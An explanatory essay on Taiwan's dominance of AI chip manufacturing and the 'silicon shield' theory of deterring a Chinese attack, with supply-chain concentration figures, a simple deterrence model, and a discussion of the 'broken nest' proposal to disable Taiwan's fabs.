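# Taiwan's Chip Industry and the "Silicon Shield": Does Dependence on Its Factories Deter War?

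## How AI chips are made and why Taiwan makes most of them

Taiwan is an island of about 23 million people off the south-east coast of China. Its factories make most of the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. The silicon shield is the theory that other countries' dependence on Taiwan's chips deters China from attacking the island. According to this theory, a war would cut China off from chips its own economy needs and give the United States a reason to intervene.

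The silicon shield theory depends on how heavily the world relies on Taiwan's factories, which varies widely by type of chip and stage of production. Taiwan has about a fifth of the world's total chipmaking capacity. Its share is far higher for the chips used in AI data centres, but the commonly quoted figure of 92% is several years old and measured something narrower than most people who quote it think.

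### From a design to a server

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the calculations that train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia sells most of them. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of market shares at each stage of the AI supply chain, puts the leading seller's share at about 86%.

Nvidia owns no chip factories. Its engineers design the circuits, which in a large accelerator contain more than a hundred billion transistors (tiny switches), using specialised software. Three firms hold 74% of the market for that software. American companies earn 51% of the world's chip-design revenue, according to *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024), a report by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American industry's trade body. Many of these companies' engineers work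 abroad. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) estimated that only 27% of design activity takes place inside the United States, and about a fifth of the world's design engineers are in India.

The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips that other companies design. The largest is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which took 72.5% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung of South Korea came second with 5.9%.

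A foundry makes chips in a factory called a fab, starting from a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 30 cm across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it, and etch away or add material where the pattern allows. They repeat these steps layer by layer for months. The process requires as many as 300 different inputs and more than 50 classes of equipment, according to an earlier report from the same consultancy and trade body (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2021). Japanese firms are strong in the chemicals, and both American and Japanese firms are strong in much of the machinery.

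The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints patterns using light with a wavelength of only 13.5 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). A laser makes this light by vaporising about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machine keeps it in a vacuum and steers it with mirrors instead of lenses. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines. Each has about 100,000 parts from more than 5,000 suppliers, including mirrors and lasers from Germany and a light source from ASML's American subsidiary. Researchers first demonstrated the principle in 1986, but ASML's machines didn't enter production fabs until 2018, after the company had spent $8 billion on the final stage of development alone. This history suggests that a competitor would need many years to catch up.

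The industry names each generation of manufacturing process with a length, such as 7 nm, 5 nm, 3 nm or 2 nm. These labels once described a real feature on the chip but are now closer to brand names, so one company's 7 nm process may resemble another's 10 nm process. A smaller number means a newer process, which fits more transistors into the same area. "Leading edge" means the newest one or two generations, currently 3 nm and 2 nm. Some AI accelerators use older processes, and in mid-2026 orders for accelerators filled TSMC's 5/4 nm production lines as well as its 3 nm ones.

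A processor this fast spends much of its time waiting for data unless it has very fast memory right beside it. AI processors therefore use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another. Taiwan does not lead in making this memory. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron supply the entire market, and SK Hynix has more than half of it.

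Advanced packaging joins processor and memory into one unit. Most accelerators use a method that TSMC calls CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), in which machines set the processor and memory stacks side by side on a thin slice of silicon with very fine wiring, then mount the assembly on a base that connects it to a circuit board. TSMC does about 90% of this work. TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* reports that demand has exceeded TSMC's capacity and that some orders have gone to the Taiwanese firm SPIL and the American firms Amkor and Intel. Ordinary packaging, which protects and connects simpler chips, is cheaper and more labour-intensive. Mainland China and Taiwan together have nearly 60% of the capacity for all types of packaging and testing, while less than 2% of that activity takes place in the United States.

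Contract manufacturers then mount the finished accelerators on boards and build them into servers. The major ones, Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, are also Taiwanese, but they have assembly plants in several countries, and a server plant is much easier to build elsewhere than a fab.

### Why fabrication concentrated in Taiwan

Taiwan makes most AI chips despite its geography. In their briefing *Taiwan*, US International Trade Commission economists Jones and Krulikowski (2024) count 96 catastrophic earthquakes on the island since 1900 and three or four typhoons in an average year. Taiwan also has droughts, and processing a single wafer takes about 2,200 gallons of water.

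Government policy explains much more. In 1974 the government chose semiconductors as a way to move the economy beyond agriculture. It set up research laboratories and industrial parks, brought in American technology, and gave tax credits of up to 35% of a fab's capital costs. In 1987 it became the largest investor in TSMC, a new company led by Morris Chang, an engineer who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments.

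Most chip companies at the time designed and made their own chips. TSMC made only chips that other companies had designed, so a customer could hand over a design without helping a competitor, and a start-up with a good design no longer needed a factory to enter the business. Design firms without factories, most of them American, multiplied and took their orders to Taiwan. TSMC grew by nearly 45% a year through the 1990s, according to SemiAnalysis, a research newsletter on the chip industry.

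The high cost of fabs favoured companies that could gather the most orders. Varas and colleagues estimated that a new fab for advanced logic chips (the kind that compute, as opposed to storing data) costs $30–40 billion to build and run over ten years. Much of that money is spent whether or not the machines are running. A foundry with hundreds of customers can keep its machines busy more easily than a company that makes only its own chips and depends on sales of its own products. As each generation of fabs cost more than the last, firms stopped making the most advanced chips. H.-S. Philip Wong and Jim Plummer wrote in a 2023 Hoover Institution book that only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could make logic chips below 10 nm at commercial scale. Two other large foundries, UMC of Taiwan and GlobalFoundries of the United States, had chosen not to compete at that level.

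Location also affects cost. In the same 2021 estimates, an advanced logic fab cost 29% more over ten years in the United States than in Taiwan or South Korea, and government incentives accounted for more than half of the gap. Taiwan's incentives covered 25–30% of the ten-year cost, compared with 10–15% for American and European ones. These figures call for some caution because they come from a trade body that was asking Congress for subsidies, which Congress then granted in the CHIPS Act of 2022. But TSMC's managers already expected higher costs than at home when the company opened a joint-venture fab in Washington state in the 1990s.

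But a company can't simply buy the experience it needs to achieve a high yield, which is the proportion of chips on a wafer that work. If a processed wafer costs $20,000 and has room for 60 large chips, a 20% yield gives 12 working chips at about $1,670 each, while an 80% yield gives 48 at about $420 each. Engineers raise the yield by running wafers and finding out which of the many hundreds of steps cause defects. The foundry with the most orders therefore learns fastest, and its better yields bring in more orders.

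Samsung's experience shows how much yield matters. It owns EUV machines and has plenty of capital, yet a market summary posted on SemiWiki, an industry forum, put its 3 nm yield at only about 20% and linked this to a loss of customers. Its 2 nm yield was higher, at 55–60%. These are outside estimates, since foundries closely guard their real yields. Liao (2026), in *Chip competition is getting fierce*, argues that Rapidus, a Japanese venture that wants to go directly to 2 nm, will find it harder to repeat a working prototype on every wafer, every day, than to make one.

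Taiwan's chipmakers also benefit from having suppliers nearby. More than 300 companies in Taiwan cover design, photomasks (the plates that carry each layer's pattern), fabrication, packaging and testing, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). When there is a problem with a chemical or a machine drifts out of tolerance, the people who can fix it are often an hour or two away. In June 2026, TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, dismissed efforts to build rival clusters in South Korea and Arizona, though he has an obvious interest in doing so (Chen, 2026, *TSMC chairman dismisses rival cluster pushes, says Taiwan's supply chain remains unmatched*). Still, while a subsidy can pay for a building in a few years, nobody has yet shown that it can produce 300 suppliers in the same time.

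### Measuring the concentration

Economists measure how far a few firms dominate a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Take each firm's market share in percent, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market with a single firm scores 100² = 10,000, while one split equally among a hundred firms scores 100. US antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

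In advanced packaging, TSMC's 90% contributes 90² = 8,100 on its own. The other firms hardly matter to the result: a single rival with the whole remaining 10% would add 100, and ten rivals with 1% each would add 10. Akimitsu leaves such remainders out, so the published 8,100 is a lower bound. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which for packaging is about 1.2. High-bandwidth memory, at 4,174, works out at 2.4. (Shares of 57, 22 and 21% produce exactly that score: 3,249 + 484 + 441.)

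The table gives Akimitsu's figures, with a row for foundries calculated from TrendForce's revenue shares.

| Step | Leading share | Index | Main location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (SK Hynix) | 4,174 | South Korea |
| Foundry work, all processes | 72.5% (TSMC) | about 5,350 | Taiwan |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | Taiwan |
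| EUV machines | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | Netherlands |

For comparison, cloud computing scores 1,410 and the use of frontier AI models about 1,150.

A step with a high score is a chokepoint, meaning that so few suppliers control it that losing them stops production downstream, only if customers also have no substitute. An input's price is a poor guide to whether they have one. If an input makes up 1% of a product's cost, doubling its price raises the product's cost by only about 1%, but without the input the product can't be made at all. Akimitsu makes this argument about gallium, a metal used in some chips. China produces about 99% of the world's gallium.

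Taiwan's chip industry also depends on other countries. Its fabs cannot make leading-edge chips without ASML's machines, and they buy gallium and other minerals from China, which threatens the island. China's exports of germanium, one of those minerals, to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024, according to the Stimson Center.

### Where the 92% figure comes from

In 2019, Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for making logic chips with processes below 10 nm, and South Korea had the other 8%. The 92% figure comes from a 2021 report by Varas and colleagues, who took it from a database of fabs kept by SEMI, an industry association. It is the source of the often-repeated claim that Taiwan makes 92% of the world's most advanced chips.

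Capacity means the number of wafers that fabs could process, not the number of chips they made or sold. The count excluded memory chips. It also excluded Intel, then the third maker of advanced logic chips, because Intel's best process was called 10 nm and so just missed the cutoff. The whole category made up 2% of the world's chipmaking capacity. In the same data, Taiwan had 20% of capacity for chips of all kinds.

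Later writers repeat the 92% figure without saying that it dates from 2019. Jones and Krulikowski give it as the figure for 2021, though the page they cite in the 2021 report shows 2019 data. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, puts it beside a newer estimate that Taiwan makes 18% of all chips, as if both were for the same year. Liu's *Beyond the Silicon Shield* reports the capacity figure as production, with Taiwan "producing around 92 percent" of the most advanced logic chips. Akimitsu lists it among 2025 market figures but cites a source from 2021.

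In an update from the consultancy and the trade body, Varadarajan and colleagues put Taiwan's share of capacity below 10 nm at 69% in 2022, with South Korea at 31% and the United States at zero. Taiwan's share of all chipmaking capacity was 18%. They expect its share below 10 nm to fall to 47% in 2032. The American zero again depends on the cutoff. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the count apparently still classed one Intel process as 10 nm, though Intel had by then renamed it "Intel 7".

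TrendForce uses a different cutoff and counts chips made at 16/14 nm and below as advanced. By that definition, Taiwan had 68% of the world's advanced foundry capacity in 2023, according to Evertiq's *Taiwan's foundry capacity share projected to decline to 41%*. I-Connect007's *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030* gives a TrendForce figure of 71% for 2021, the same year as the two trade commission economists' 92%.

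So for advanced logic chips as a broad class, a share of around 70% is better supported than 92%. Taiwan's share is less certain closer to the leading edge. Taiwan's economics ministry expects 85% of production below 5 nm to be in Taiwan in 2030 and 15% in the United States, according to TrendForce (2026). Those shares total 100% without Samsung's fabs in South Korea, so the forecast probably covers only TSMC's output. Taiwan was briefly behind on the newest process. Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm-class products on the market in early 2026, before TSMC's customers did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). However, reaching the market first is weak evidence of production volume, which is what customers depend on.

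According to the most recent figures, which cover only TSMC, the company still makes about nine in ten of its advanced wafers in Taiwan. Handel Jones, who runs the consultancy International Business Strategies, told the *New York Times* in December 2026 that TSMC processes 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers a month in Taiwan and about 30,000 in Arizona, where it has just promised to spend another $100 billion. This account comes from a Taiwanese news report, SETN's *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況* (2026).

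Market trackers tend to count AI accelerators by seller rather than by place of manufacture, so Taiwan's share has to be estimated. Nvidia has about 86% of sales, and Haver Analytics cites a report from November 2025 that Nvidia bought all its top chips from TSMC. If nine-tenths of those started as wafers in Taiwan, Nvidia's chips alone would put Taiwan's share near 77%, and accelerators that AMD and Google design, which TSMC also makes, would push it higher. This estimate is rough, and TSMC has competitors. Samsung has won orders for at least one Nvidia accelerator and for Tesla's AI chips, and China has its own chipmakers. But the estimate probably understates the dependence on Taiwan, because even the chips that TSMC makes in Arizona go back there for packaging, so nearly every accelerator Nvidia sells passes through the island.

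### China's claim and the American position

The People's Republic of China has never governed Taiwan. Japan ruled the island from 1895 until its defeat in 1945, when the Republic of China, then the government of all China, took it over. Four years later that government lost a civil war to the Communists and retreated to Taipei, and the Communists founded the People's Republic on the mainland. For decades, each government claimed to be the only legitimate government of all China.

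Taiwan is now a democracy and has elected its president directly since 1996. It has its own army, currency, courts and passports, and its constitution still calls the state the Republic of China. Only about a dozen countries recognise it diplomatically. Beijing regards Taiwan as a province of China and says it prefers peaceful unification. But a Chinese law passed in 2005 authorises "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if the possibilities for peaceful unification run out, and it lets Beijing decide when that has happened.

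The United States moved its recognition from Taipei to Beijing in 1979 and let its defence treaty with Taiwan lapse a year later. It "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, but American diplomats chose that word because it stops short of agreement. The Taiwan Relations Act, which Congress passed in 1979, commits the United States to provide Taiwan with weapons for its defence and to maintain its own capacity to resist an attack on the island, but does not commit it to use that capacity.

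The United States leaves open whether it would fight for Taiwan, a policy called strategic ambiguity. Its defenders say that Beijing has to reckon with American intervention, while Taipei cannot count on it and so has reason not to provoke a war by declaring independence. Beijing also has to guess at Washington's interests, which include chips, because no treaty spells them out. President Biden said several times in 2021 and 2022 that American forces would defend Taiwan, but each time officials said afterwards that the policy had not changed.

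## How chip dependence is supposed to prevent a war

The silicon shield got its name from Craig Addison, a journalist in Hong Kong who had edited the trade magazine *Electronic Business Asia*. In a newspaper comment piece, *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (2000), he argued that the United States would probably fight for Taiwan because its economy ran on Taiwanese electronics. He later added a second argument, that China would hold back to avoid harming itself. Writers now often treat the two arguments as one, but each depends on a different country's needs, so one can weaken while the other holds.

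### Addison's two arguments

Addison based the first argument on a comparison with Kuwait, which Iraq invaded in August 1990 and an American-led coalition freed early the next year. Addison thought the coalition fought mostly to keep Kuwait's oil flowing, and that the United States would likewise protect the supply of electronics from Taiwan.

Addison's argument covered computers as well as chips. Taiwan was then the third-largest producer of computer hardware, after the United States and Japan. Besides TSMC, he named Acer, which sold computers, and Quanta, which built laptops for other brands. He argued that an attack that stopped their deliveries could ruin IBM, Dell, Hewlett-Packard and Cisco and wipe trillions of dollars off the value of technology shares. He thought American intervention was "highly probable".

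By May 2001, a few months before his book *Silicon Shield* came out, Addison was calling it "certain" in the Taipei Times. He also described how business needs would turn into policy. Dell had bought $4.5 billion of parts in Taiwan the previous year, and more than 300 American chip designers got over half of their wafers from Taiwanese foundries. Addison expected the heads of Dell and Cisco, who both supported President George W. Bush, to press the president to act if the parts stopped coming. Bush had said in April that American forces would protect Taiwan. Addison suggested that Bush perhaps had the industry in mind, but gave no evidence.

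Within a decade, Taiwanese companies had moved much of their laptop and phone production to mainland China, as Addison recounts in *The Evolution of Taiwan's Silicon Shield* (2022), so a war would also have hit factories on Chinese soil. Addison therefore argued in his 2009 documentary that China would refrain from attacking because a war would damage its own economy. Andy Grove, a former head of Intel, called this "the computing equivalent of mutually assured destruction", after the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed itself.

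The film also likened the two economies to Europe's coal and steel industries, which governments tied together after the Second World War to make another war harder. According to the review in the Taipei Times (2009), one of Addison's interviewees objected that the European countries were already states when they joined their industries, while Taiwan's status is what the dispute is about.

People in Taipei were already making a similar argument before Addison's first article. *Taiwan's Economic Clout May Be Its Shield* (Los Angeles Times, 2000) describes a widespread belief there that business ties had made war much less likely. At least 40,000 Taiwanese firms had invested about $24 billion on the mainland and employed as many as 6 million people. But those investments also gave Beijing leverage over Taiwan. Acer and several other large firms had just publicly declared support for unification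 under Chinese threats.

### Two mechanisms with different audiences

The self-harm argument depends only on China's leaders, who must know that a war would stop the supply of chips and must care about losing it. It does not require any other government to promise to fight.

The intervention argument requires more conditions. The United States must depend on Taiwan's chips, its leaders must decide that access to them is worth a war, and China's leaders must expect that decision before they choose whether to attack. Analysts doubt the second condition most. Roger Chifeng Liu, who reads Addison's book as an argument about American defence, notes that economic dependence does not automatically produce reliable military commitments.

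Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens the attacker with harm in return, from deterrence by denial, which makes the attacker expect to fail or gain nothing. The harm China would do to itself by attacking counts as punishment, though an unusual kind, because much of it would happen even if no one retaliated. If the United States intervened, it could punish China by cutting off its trade or deny it success by sinking the invasion fleet.

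In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) describe a kind of denial that does not require an American fleet. An invader who captured the fabs would lose access to the foreign machines, software and chemicals they depend on, and the fabs could not produce chips. They conclude that the whole supply network deters China and that TSMC alone would not, because a TSMC that needed no outside help would be a reason to invade.

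Taiwanese officials and executives adjust the argument to their audience. Officials in Taipei tell American foreign-policy circles that "Taiwan is indispensable" to US security, according to *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein, 2026). Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, also had Beijing in mind when he told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories "non-operable" and bring economic turmoil to both sides. The *Taipei Times* reported that he called TSMC's place in the Chinese economy a deterrent. A year later he told the *New York Times* that semiconductors would not cause China to invade, but also that China "will not not invade Taiwan because of semiconductors", as quoted in the online magazine *Domino Theory*. The two interviews are hard to reconcile. Liu had customers to reassure in both, so neither is strong evidence of how Beijing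 thinks.

American and Chinese dependence have also changed at different times. Addison's original idea concerned American needs, but by 2021 China relied on Taiwan's chips too, according to McKinney's *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (2024). The extent of China's reliance today is less clear. Domino Theory puts Taiwan's share of China's chip imports at about 36%. Denny Roy of the East-West Center writes in Asia Times that China gets about a third of its semiconductors from Taiwan, which may not be the same measure.

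Neither figure shows how hard the chips would be to replace. American export controls limit which AI accelerators China can buy, including ones that TSMC makes, so China already does without some of the chips that a war would cut off. The experts Domino Theory interviewed in 2024 generally thought the self-harm argument was out of date, partly because of these controls and partly because China is building up its own chipmakers. One of them, the former Taiwanese legislator Jason Hsu, had written less than two years earlier that China's dependence served as a form of deterrence (Hsu, 2022).

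Washington has since loosened the controls. In 2026 it cleared the sale of Nvidia's H200 accelerator to around ten Chinese companies, according to Pham and Scholten. If the self-harm argument is right, such sales give China slightly more to lose from a war.

### A simple decision rule

Both mechanisms fit into one inequality. China attacks when

V + K − L − qW > S

Here V is the political value of controlling Taiwan, as China's leaders see it, and K is the value of the fabs China would capture. L is the economic loss China would suffer even if the United States stayed out. The chance that the United States intervenes is q, and W is the further loss to China if it does. S is the value of waiting, which includes the chance of gaining Taiwan later without a war. The self-harm argument is about L, and the intervention argument is about q.

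Suppose that V = 100, K = 0, L = 60, q = 0.5, W = 100 and S = 0. The left side is then

100 + 0 − 60 − (0.5 × 100) = −10

This is less than S, so China does not attack. If q falls to 0.35, the left side becomes 100 + 0 − 60 − 35 = +5, and China attacks. The threshold is q = 0.4. These numbers are made up and show only how a marginal factor can decide the outcome, since China's wish for Taiwan is equally strong in both cases.

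The table changes one number at a time from the same starting point.

| Change | Left side | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | 0 | No attack |
| American intervention less likely (q = 0.35) | +5 | 0 | Attack |
| China less dependent on Taiwan's chips (L = 45) | +5 | 0 | Attack |
| Control of Taiwan worth twice as much (V = 200) | +90 | 0 | Attack |
| Waiting looks harmful (S = −15) | −10 | −15 | Attack |

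K, the value to Beijing of seizing the fabs, is zero here because captured fabs would soon lack machines, parts and materials. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, called them a "hollow prize" for Beijing in 2022. Other analysts give K a positive value, especially if the contest over AI makes the fabs worth seizing or worth keeping from the United States.

Several recent events bear on q, though nobody can quantify their effect. Fortune's *Trump thinks Taiwan is a 'very good negotiating chip' with China* (2026) reports that in May 2026 President Trump said he was holding back arms sales to Taiwan and called them "a very good negotiating chip". Chinese leaders could take this as a sign that he would not fight. They have also tried to lower q. Noury (2026), in *China fires verbal warning shot at US over Taiwan*, reports that Xi Jinping, China's leader,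 warned Trump the same month that a misstep over Taiwan could push their countries toward direct confrontation. That September Xi urged Trump to "oppose" Taiwan's independence, a stronger word than the Biden administration's statement that it did "not support" independence. Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call*, add that the White House had not released its account of the meeting, so Trump's answer is unknown.

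Chips account for only part of L and q. A war would also bring sanctions and stop shipping, and the United States has reasons to defend Taiwan that are unrelated to electronics. Suppose chips account for 20 of the 60 points in L and 0.15 of the 0.5 in q. Without them, the left side would be 100 − 40 − 35 = +25. With them it is −10, a difference of 35 points. That is enough to prevent war in this example, but it would not be enough if the left side without chips were +50, and it would be unnecessary if the left side were already −20. Even a real silicon shield therefore matters only when the decision is fairly close.

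The rule omits the chance that an invasion fails. It also treats an attack as a single choice, although a blockade would bring different losses and a different chance of drawing in the United States than an invasion would. Addison thought the shield would deter a blockade or a missile barrage as well as an invasion.

The values are also only what China's leaders believe them to be. A deterrent that works only on leaders who understand it is less secure than a navy, whose ships any general can count. Addison wrote in 2001 that Chinese officers plainly did not understand Taiwan's place in the electronics supply chain. He was counting on Jiang Zemin, then China's president, to understand it. Jiang had trained as an engineer and served as minister of electronics, and his son was a partner in a Shanghai fab.

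### Objections and replies

The Chinese Communist Party claimed Taiwan long before the island made strategically important chips. Chien-Huei Wu, a researcher at Taiwan's Academia Sinica, told Domino Theory that China would invade out of nationalism or national pride, "not for TSMC". The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, accepts that reliance on Taiwan's chips would make using force more damaging, but says this reliance does not reduce China's desire for control and is unlikely to work as a shield.

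The age of the claim is a good reason to doubt that China would go to war to get chips, but less reason to doubt that chips could deter it. A deterrent does not have to remove the motive for war. Under the rule, L can exceed V even if V is entirely political.

A harder problem for the theory is that China also did not invade in the decades before Taiwan had a chip industry. Other things must have been enough to prevent a war then, and they may be enough now. Addison's film credits the silicon shield with keeping the crisis of 1995–96, when China fired missiles into waters near Taiwan, from growing into an invasion. But Lee Teng-hui, Taiwan's president at the time, told him that China had never meant to attack and that the army was pressing Jiang to send Taiwan a message before its first presidential election. Addison interviewed no Chinese officials who could have settled the matter. William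 Perry, the American defence secretary during the crisis, said in the film that the shield raised the stakes but was not an absolute deterrent.

China's leaders may go to war even if they foresee the economic damage. Defense Priorities argues that Beijing might accept enormous economic losses if it thought unification was otherwise at risk. Roy, in Asia Times, expects any Chinese leader to go to war if Taiwan seemed to be leaving for good, this threatened his hold on power, and force looked like the only option left. Roy cites Hong Kong as a precedent. In the early 1980s, many observers expected China to let Britain stay because the colony made money for China. China took it back in 1997 anyway, and from 2020 dismantled its civil liberties at some risk to its economy.

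Hong Kong is good evidence that the Party puts control above profit, but weak evidence of how much it would sacrifice for control, since Britain handed the city over without a fight and the losses were tiny beside those of a war with the United States. Roy's argument implies that the shield would be weakest if China's leaders came to believe that time was against them. S would then turn negative, and they might attack despite losses that would have stopped them before. While peaceful unification still looks possible, China can hope to get Taiwan later with smaller losses, so a high L is a good reason to wait. Roy concludes that the shield discourages war for now.

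The Taipei Times review of the film makes a related complaint, that Addison assumed leaders weigh gains and losses rationally. The rule can account for national pride by including it in V. Overconfidence is a more serious problem, because the shield depends on leaders estimating L and q roughly correctly, and those who expect to win in a few days will underestimate both.

Dependence could also make Washington less willing to fight. In September 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said he had asked Taiwan, "if you have 95%, how am I gonna get it to protect you?" (KEYT). According to the South China Morning Post, Lutnick treated the concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan as a vulnerability for America rather than a guarantee of the island's safety.

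Roy thinks Lutnick's version of the argument fails on timing. An F-35 fighter takes about 18 months to build and a destroyer about five years, so losing Taiwan's chips would slow the production of new weapons without disabling those American forces already have.

A better version of the argument is that fighting around Taiwan would probably stop the fabs, whoever won. Before a war, the United States has a strong interest in threatening to intervene, because the threat might save the chip supply. Once the fabs have stopped, most of that interest is gone, and China's leaders can foresee this. Kuwait's oil, by contrast, would still be in the ground after the fighting. Goldstein, who is affiliated with Defense Priorities, argues that protecting TSMC's plants cannot justify a war with a nuclear-armed China. A paper from the think tank makes the same comparison and concludes that such a war would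 cost the United States far more than any chip shortage.

The reply is that the United States has other reasons to fight, and chips need only add to them. If China took Taiwan, it would control territory close to Japan, an American treaty ally, and other countries in the region would trust American promises less. Intervention might also come early enough to save some production, for instance by breaking a blockade before the fabs ran out of materials. China's leaders don't have to be sure that the United States would intervene, since a 40% chance is enough to deter them in the worked example. Still, this reply gives up most of what Addison claimed in 2001. If other interests bring the United States in, chips become one consideration among several, and officials in a divided administration could cite them for or against intervening.

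Some critics also argue that faith in the shield has made Taiwan easier to attack. The National Interest's *The 'Silicon Shield' Is a Danger to Taiwan and America* warns that the shield invites Taipei "to seek security in vulnerability", trusting others to defend it. Defense Priorities, citing that article, says belief in the shield has probably contributed to Taiwan's low military spending. Neither source shows that Taiwan would have spent more without its chips. If the critics are right, the chip industry has made an invasion easier to carry out as well as more economically damaging.

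### What each mechanism predicts

Continued peace is weak evidence for the silicon shield, because nearly every theory about Taiwan predicts peace most of the time. Other evidence can have the same problem. Domino Theory reports at least 41 notifications to Congress of arms sales to Taiwan between 2017, when talks about a TSMC fab in Arizona began, and 2024, compared with 27 in the previous ten years. The increase could fit the intervention mechanism, if chips had raised Taiwan's value to Washington, but the United States was also growing more hostile to China in those years and might have sold the weapons anyway.

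The most useful evidence comes from changes that affect only one of the two mechanisms. Export controls reduce China's use of advanced Taiwanese chips without reducing America's, so tighter controls should make China bolder if it is restrained by fear of harming itself. If fear of American intervention restrains China, the greater danger is the new fabs in Arizona, which reduce American dependence first. Pham and Scholten expect both effects, and warn that China's drive for self-sufficiency and America's attempt to bring chipmaking home each weaken deterrence.

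The table sets out what researchers should find if each mechanism has a strong effect, and what they should find if chips matter little.

| Evidence | China fears harming itself | China fears American intervention | Chips matter little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other wars | States avoid attacking suppliers they cannot replace | Great powers fight to protect suppliers they cannot replace | Security and territory outweigh trade |
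| China's conduct | Caution rises and falls with China's need for Taiwan's chips; trade sanctions on Taiwan spare chips | Caution rises and falls with signs that America would fight | Caution follows the military balance and Taiwan's moves toward independence |
| Economic estimates | China's losses from missing chips are large compared with its other losses from a war | America's losses are large, and intervention could prevent a good part of them | Sanctions and lost shipping do most of the damage, or intervention could save few chips |
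| War games | Players on the Chinese side delay or limit attacks to keep chips flowing | Players on the American side join the war partly to save the supply | Players rarely mention chips when they decide |
| Opinion surveys | Chinese respondents who hear about chip losses are less willing to support force | American respondents who hear about chips are more willing to defend Taiwan | Mentioning chips changes few answers |
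| Factories abroad | China grows bolder as its own fabs improve | American commitment weakens as fabs open in the United States | Neither change has much effect |

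## Threats to destroy or disable the factories

If captured fabs cannot make chips, the prospect of owning them gives China no extra reason to attack. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) proposed that Taiwan guarantee this by threatening to destroy its own fabs if China invades. The article, published in the US Army War College journal *Parameters*, takes its title from the Chinese proverb "Beneath a broken nest, how (can) there be any whole eggs?"

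### The broken nest proposal

McKinney and Harris thought China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with navy contacts had told them that China's military aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond. This is one unnamed person's account, and 14 hours seems very optimistic for an island of 23 million people. But if China's leaders expect to win, a threat to defeat their invasion will not deter them. McKinney and Harris therefore looked for punishments that would follow even a successful conquest and would not require the United States to go to war.

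The main punishment threatened was the destruction of TSMC's fabs. Chinese factories made only 6% of the chips China used in 2020, so McKinney and Harris expected the loss of TSMC to paralyse China's high-tech industries in the middle of a war and hurt its economy for years afterwards.

China might not believe the threat, because carrying it out would ruin Taiwan's most valuable industry when it was too late to prevent the invasion. McKinney and Harris suggested an automatic mechanism that would destroy the fabs once an invasion was confirmed. They also wanted Taiwan's leaders to declare in advance that they would never let the industry fall into an enemy's hands. The United States and its allies, they proposed, should plan to evacuate the engineers who run the fabs. McKinney later wrote that the Chinese science-fiction series *The Three-Body Problem* partly inspired the idea. In the novels,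 humanity tries to deter an alien invasion by threatening to reveal the location of both worlds, which would lead to their destruction.

McKinney and Harris cite Sweden as a precedent. During the Second World War, Sweden threatened to wreck the iron mines that supplied Germany's arms industry, and Germany never invaded. But Sweden also sold Germany the ore, so Germany had little need to seize the mines, and it is hard to tell how much the threat helped deter an invasion.

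The plan also called for Taiwan to buy mobile missiles and sea mines, prepare its people for guerrilla war, and aim missiles at Chinese fabs, including one in Shanghai that belongs to SMIC, China's largest foundry. The United States would prepare sanctions with its allies and might signal that, after an invasion, it would let Japan, South Korea and Australia build nuclear weapons. It would also reassure China that it did not plan to support Taiwan's independence, so that China would lose less by waiting. McKinney and Harris wrote that none of the punishments would be enough alone.

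### What the threat changes in China's decision

Under the decision rule in the previous section, China attacks when V + K − L − qW > S. The base example comes to −10 because K, the value of the captured fabs, is zero. If China's leaders think the fabs are worth 15, the left side becomes

100 + 15 − 60 − (0.5 × 100) = +5

and China attacks. A fully credible threat of destruction returns K to zero and the left side to −10.

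China doesn't have to be certain that Taiwan would carry out the threat. If its leaders put the chance of destruction at p, the fabs are worth 15 × (1 − p) to them, and the left side is

−10 + 15 × (1 − p)

This is positive only if p is below one-third, so a one-in-three chance of destruction would deter an attack in this example. If the fabs were worth 50, the chance would have to be at least 80%. The threat therefore has to be most believable when the fabs are most valuable, which is also when Taiwan would lose most by destroying them.

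The threat could also make the United States less likely to intervene. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, point out that once the fabs are gone, the United States has less practical reason to launch a counter-offensive. In the earlier example, chips account for 0.15 of the 0.5 chance of intervention. If the threat removes that part, q falls to 0.35 and the left side is 100 + 0 − 60 − 35 = +5, the same as without the threat.

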